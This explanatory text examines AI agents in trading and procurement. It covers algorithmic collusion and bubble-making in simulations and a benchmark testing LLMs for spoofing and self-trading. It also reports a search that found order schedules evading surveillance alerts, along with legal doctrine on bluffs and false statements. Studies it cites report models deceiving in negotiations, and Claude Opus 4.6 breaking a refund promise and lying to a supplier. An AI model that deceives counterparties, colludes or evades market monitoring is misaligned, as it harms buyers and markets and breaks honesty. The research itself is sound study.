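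Several algorithms can also learn to cooperate. Goldstein (2026), in *AI Trading in Financial Markets*, reports two sets of experiments with Winston Dou and Yan Ji in which informed speculators are learning algorithms. Each keeps a table of how much profit it expects from every action in every situation, and updates the entry after each trade:

new estimate = (1 − *a*) × old estimate + *a* × latest result,

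where *a* is the weight on new experience. If *a* is 0.1, the old estimate is $10 and the latest result is $30, the new estimate is $12.

In one set of experiments, the algorithmic speculators would earn more as a group if they all traded gently on their information, because aggressive trading moves the price against them. With little random trading in the market, they learned to hold back, and to punish cheating by trading aggressively when the price crossed a threshold, which they treated as a sign of it. With a lot of random trading, they also held back, but only because they had learned from a few bad results to avoid aggressive trades. Goldstein calls this "artificial stupidity". At levels in between, they did not collude.

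The other set used algorithms that could plan ahead. When a share's true value rose, they bought together and pushed its price past that value. Investors who follow trends bought too, and the algorithms sold before the price came back down. Dou (2026), in *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning*, gives two reasons why such a scheme should fail. Once the bubble is large, each speculator has an incentive to abandon the plan, and if no bubble forms, the others have trouble punishing whichever speculator didn't help. Without communicating, the algorithms learned rules that overcame both problems when trend-following was strong.

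Goldstein argues that these results are credible for real markets because an algorithm, unlike a human volunteer, has no information about whether it is in a laboratory. That removes one source of error, but the simulated market is still much simpler than a real one, where rivals would study the pattern and trade against it. Most buying agents also learn differently. A language-model agent that negotiates valve purchases does not normally update its model after each deal, although a company could train one on its profits.

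If an algorithm of this kind appeared in a real market, a US prosecutor would have trouble finding anyone who intended the manipulation. The case would be easier if the firm noticed the pattern and left the algorithm running. A US Senate bill of December 2023, the FAIRR Act, would have made anyone who deploys an AI system liable for its securities violations unless they had taken reasonable steps to prevent them. Rauterberg points out that this would in effect replace intent with negligence. Congress did not pass the bill before its term ended in January 2025. The EU's definition of manipulation already fits learning algorithms better, because a misleading signal can be enough even without intent.

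### TradeGauntlet

The algorithms in those simulations did not use a language model. *TradeGauntlet* (Nandi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) tested two language models, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, on legitimate jobs in a simulated order book. The agent had to either buy 40 lots cheaply or act as a market maker, which keeps offers open both to buy and to sell. It saw the book once a minute for 12 minutes and replied with orders. Software checked the orders for three patterns that resemble spoofing, and for trades in which an account deals with itself.

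Neither Sonnet nor Haiku produced a spoofing pattern in 1,680 sessions. Without controls, Sonnet traded with itself in 10 of 30 market-making sessions. Self-trades can make a market look busier than it is. When the prompt included a one-sentence reminder about conduct, the number of sessions with self-trades fell to 2 of 30. Haiku rarely traded with itself, and the reminder had no detectable benefit for it but reduced the amount it traded. A check that rejected self-trading orders brought the count to zero for both models, but this isn't evidence about their behaviour because the check made self-trades impossible. Together with other limits, the check also reduced Sonnet's two-sided trading by about 15%.

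Nandi and colleagues then wrote a search program that tried many schedules of orders and rewarded those that profited from moving the price without setting off an alert. In one setting, the best schedule earned about 81% as much as a crude spoofing script and caused no alerts in 100 new sessions. The researchers also trained a detector on similar schedules. It caught all 2,400 sessions that used schedules found by the search, but it also flagged 15 of 100 sessions of a large, legitimate market maker.

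The conduct rules worked better on real price movements from 2012 than in the calm simulator. Schedules that had gone unnoticed in the simulator set off alerts in 16 to 23 of 30 periods. A new search on the real prices found schedules that set off alerts in only three or four, although in one setting this cut profit by about 70%. All the profit figures depend on how strongly displayed orders move prices. In a separate simulator where that response was not fixed in advance, displayed orders moved the price, but making them six times as large added almost nothing at first.

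The researchers also asked Sonnet to take over the search, and it refused in all 240 rounds. Its refusal protects a market only from people who rely on that model, since the search program needed no language model. The finding of no spoofing also has limits, because each session was short, the models ran without step-by-step reasoning, and they had little opportunity to discover a tactic by trial and error.

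A trading program can also move a price by publishing posts. In *Exploring Sentiment Manipulation by LLM-Enabled Intelligent Trading Agents* (2025), a program that learned from its trading profits used small language models to write posts and learned to make money by changing the posts' tone. A regulator that watches only orders would miss the cause of the price movement.

### Bluffs and false statements about valves

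The valve supplier in the earlier example would accept $36, but its agent has a reason to claim that it wouldn't. In general, a buyer can cancel a contract or claim damages if it agreed because of a false statement of fact that it was entitled to rely on.

| What the supplier's agent writes | The truth | The usual legal result |
|---|---|---|
| "We cannot go below $40" | It would accept $36 | The statement is a bluff, and the contract stands |
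| "Another buyer has offered $42" | Nobody has | The manufacturer can cancel or claim its loss if it relied on the statement |
| "These valves are certified" | They are not | The supplier has also broken a promise in the contract, even if it believed the statement |

A firm's real limit is a fact, which makes a bluff about it harder to justify. An English judge said in 1885 that the state of a man's mind is as much a fact as the state of his digestion. Courts still usually tolerate such bluffs, because experienced negotiators expect them and shouldn't rely on them. The American Bar Association's conduct rules treat a lawyer's statements about an acceptable settlement in much the same way.

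That convention depends on the listener knowing it. A buying agent that takes "we cannot go below $40" literally may settle at $40 when the supplier would have accepted $36, and its owner would probably have no legal claim. The supplier's agent could also turn its bluff into a false statement of fact by adding a supporting detail, such as "our castings alone cost $38", which language models are good at supplying.

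The claim about a rival offer is a statement of fact. In a 1952 Massachusetts case, Kabatchnick v. Hanover-Elm, a landlord told a tenant that somebody else had offered $10,000 a year for the premises. The tenant agreed to pay that much and later alleged that the landlord had invented the offer. The court let the tenant sue for deceit. If the manufacturer believes the false $42 offer and pays $41.50 for valves it could have had for $40, it loses $1,500 on 1,000 valves, which is less than most lawsuits cost.

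The certificate is the most serious of the three and the easiest for the buyer to act on. Under US sales law, a factual description of the goods that forms part of the bargain is a warranty, and the buyer does not have to prove the seller knew it was false. But "certified" is vague, and the valves may have a genuine certificate for 25 bar. If the agent knows the buyer needs 40 bar and leaves out the 25 bar rating, a court may treat the half-truth as a false statement.

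### Who is bound, and whose knowledge counts

Perhaps no one at the supplier has read any of these sentences. Under section 14 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which 49 US states have adopted, two parties' electronic agents can still form a contract even if no individual knew of or reviewed what they did. According to the official comment, the necessary intention comes from how people programmed and used the machines.

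The UNCITRAL Model Law on Automated Contracting (2024), a United Nations template for national laws, also assigns responsibility for what an automated system does. The system's actions count as those of the person who uses it to take them, unless the parties have agreed on another method. If a party could not reasonably have expected its system's action, the other party cannot rely on that action if it knew or should have known that it was unexpected. For example, if the supplier's agent offered 1,000 valves for $40 in total, the manufacturer could hardly insist on the deal. But if the agent offered them at $34 each, the manufacturer might reasonably believe that the supplier wanted to clear its stock.

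A company can also be held responsible for what its agent says. In Moffatt v. Air Canada (2024), a chatbot on the airline's website misinformed a customer about refunds for bereavement fares. Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The Canadian small-claims tribunal rejected this and awarded the customer 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages for negligent misrepresentation. The ruling does not bind other courts, but it shows why a supplier would struggle to avoid liability by blaming its agent.

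Deciding whose knowledge counts is harder, and Singapore's highest court had to do so in Quoine v B2C2 (2020), where two programs had traded at an absurd price. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and B2C2 traded on it automatically. In April 2017 a fault cut off Quoine's price data and left its order book almost empty. B2C2's program then used a fallback price of 10 bitcoin for one ether, about 250 times the market rate, and sold roughly 309 ether for 3,092 bitcoin. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, arguing that they rested on a mistake B2C2 could not honestly exploit.

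The majority looked at what B2C2's programmer knew or believed from when he wrote the program until the trades took place. He had set the fallback price to protect B2C2 if data went missing, and had not planned to profit from somebody else's mistake. Quoine therefore had no right to cancel the trades. One of the five judges disagreed and would have asked what an honest trader would have thought on seeing the trades. Any trader would have recognised a mistake.

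The majority's test suits programs that always respond to the same input in the same way, but it gives an odd result for a language-model agent. Suppose the supplier's agent reads a test report that says 25 bar and writes that the valves hold 40 bar. The programmer never saw the report, and the sales manager never saw the message. If a salesperson had done this, a court would usually treat what the salesperson knew as the company's knowledge, but no settled rule does the same for software.

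This gap matters less for the certificate than for spoofing, because the buyer can sue for breach of warranty without proving knowledge. Under England's Misrepresentation Act 1967, a supplier must also pay damages for a false statement unless it proves that it had reasonable grounds to believe it. The gap matters more for fraud, which generally requires proof that the supplier knew the statement was false or did not care whether it was true. The supplier's instructions to its agent could then be as useful as the programmer's testimony was against Coscia, especially if they included one that would be hard to explain, such as "always mention a competing offer".

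EU regulation of AI adds little here. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) explains that most agents are AI systems under the EU AI Act, but that most of the Act's duties apply only to high-risk systems. High-risk systems include safety components of certain products, as well as systems used in eight listed areas, such as education and justice. An agent that only negotiates the price of valves would usually not be high-risk.

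### How often agents lie

Several recent experiments measure deception in conversations, though none uses a purchase between two manufacturers.

Zhe Su and colleagues (2025) gave agents goals that conflicted with telling the truth, such as helping to sell a used car with flaws. Every model was truthful less than half the time, and the other answers included both evasions and falsehoods. Models steered towards honesty could still lie. Marwa Abdulhai and colleagues (2025) tested eight models in four kinds of conversation, including negotiation. The models were deceptive in about 26% of their turns even when their goals looked harmless. Additional training on whole conversations reduced deception by 77.6% compared with other models trained to follow instructions.

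Pressure to sell can make models more deceptive, even when they are instructed to be honest. When Batu El and James Zou (2025) trained models on feedback from simulated customers, sales rose by 6.3% and deceptive marketing rose by 14.0%, although the prompts told the models to stay truthful. Competition for customers had a similar effect in Tang and colleagues' tool market, described earlier.

Newer models have lied to suppliers too. Andon Labs, a company that has agents run a simulated vending business for a year, reported in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 promised a customer a refund and never paid it. It also falsely told a supplier that it bought from no one else. The model had been instructed to do whatever it took to maximise its bank balance, so this shows how it behaved under an extreme instruction. But an ordinary purchasing department might write something similar without thinking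 about how an agent would read it.

Instructions to deceive have a clearer effect than instructions to be honest. In the second-hand market that Wang and colleagues built, agents told to cheat overstated the quality of their goods far more often, although some models mostly did not comply.

Agents sometimes make false statements that gain them nothing. Gardhouse and colleagues recount how Claude, while running a small office shop for Anthropic in 2025, proposed to deliver products in person wearing a blue blazer. An honesty instruction may not prevent such inventions, because the model isn't trying to deceive anyone, but a buyer who relies on an invented certificate loses as much as if the deception had been deliberate.

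These rates do not measure how often a selling agent would break contract law, because the studies generally do not separate bluffs from false claims about goods. A supplier could test its own agent by giving it a limit of $36, no competing offer and a certificate for 25 bar, and running 300 negotiations with buyers that need 40 bar. It could then count each kind of false statement separately.

Ordinary code can prevent some of the worst deceptions. The supplier's software could copy certificate details into messages directly from the certificate, and block any message about a rival offer that doesn't match one in its records. The agent could still bluff about its negotiating limit.

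### The two kinds of law compared

| | Spoofing on an exchange | A false statement in the valve negotiation |
|---|---|---|
| Victim | Traders who react to the fake orders, and others who rely on the price | The manufacturer, and sometimes firms that later rely on the valves |
| Proof of intent | Intent to cancel in the United States, while a misleading effect can be enough in the EU | Knowledge or recklessness for fraud, and none for a broken warranty |
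| Who can detect it | The exchange and the regulator, which can see every order | The manufacturer, if it checks |
| Remedy | Fines, trading bans and prison | Cancellation or damages, and prosecution for serious fraud |

Detection is probably the most important difference. At Coscia's trial, an exchange's compliance director could compare his orders with everyone else's and testify that no one else had such a pattern. Suppose the supplier's agent invents a $42 offer in 500 negotiations. Each manufacturer has a single believable message, and only the supplier has all 500. If the lie costs each manufacturer $1,500, their combined loss is $750,000, but no manufacturer has a claim worth taking to court.

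The manufacturer has better evidence of what the other side said than prosecutors have in a spoofing case. A spoofing order contains no statement of purpose, so prosecutors have to infer the trader's intent. The supplier stated in its message that the valves are certified, and the manufacturer can keep a signed copy. It can check that claim with the organisation that issued the certificate, but it would need the supplier's records to disprove the claim of a rival offer.

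### Whether private lies stay private

When a supplier bluffs a manufacturer, the harm falls mostly on the manufacturer, because the supplier gains what the manufacturer loses and no public price moves. A spoofer, by contrast, changes what every trader on the exchange sees.

A false certificate is different because firms that took no part in the negotiation use it. The manufacturer copies it into the pump's safety file, the pump's buyer relies on that file, and an insurer may base its premium on it.

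Many separate lies can also damage a market even if no single lie travels. The economist George Akerlof showed in 1970 how this happens when buyers cannot tell good products from bad ones. Suppose a certified valve is worth $44 to a buyer and an uncertified one is worth $20. If a share *f* of all certificates is false, the most a buyer should pay for a valve that claims to be certified is

$44 × (1 − *f*) + $20 × *f* = $44 − $24 × *f*.

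With one false certificate in ten, buyers would still pay up to $41.60. An honest supplier that needs at least $36 can stay in business until a third of the certificates are false. Beyond that, honest suppliers leave, the share of false certificates rises, and buyers offer even less. Manufacturers only have to learn from experience that certificates are unreliable for this to happen, without hearing the details of one another's bad purchases.

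Buyers can stop this decline by checking certificates at their source. A buying agent could query the test laboratory's database for every order, which few human buyers have time to do. Such checks work only for facts that an independent organisation records, and nobody keeps an independent record of rival offers or of how much a buyer really wants.

Faking demand is the closest equivalent to spoofing in agent commerce. Suppose a merchant with a large stock of castings has its agents ask 30 valve suppliers for quotes on 10,000 valves each. Together, the suppliers see what looks like demand for 300,000 valves, and some order castings to prepare. The merchant sells its stock at a higher price and lets the inquiries lapse. The scheme fails if suppliers wait for firm orders before buying castings, as careful ones do.

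The US spoofing ban would not apply, because no exchange is involved and a request for a quote isn't an offer anyone can accept. The merchant may still have committed fraud, since pretending to want valves is a false statement about its intentions. But each supplier sees only that one customer didn't buy, which is common. To find the pattern, somebody would have to compare inquiries across all 30 suppliers.
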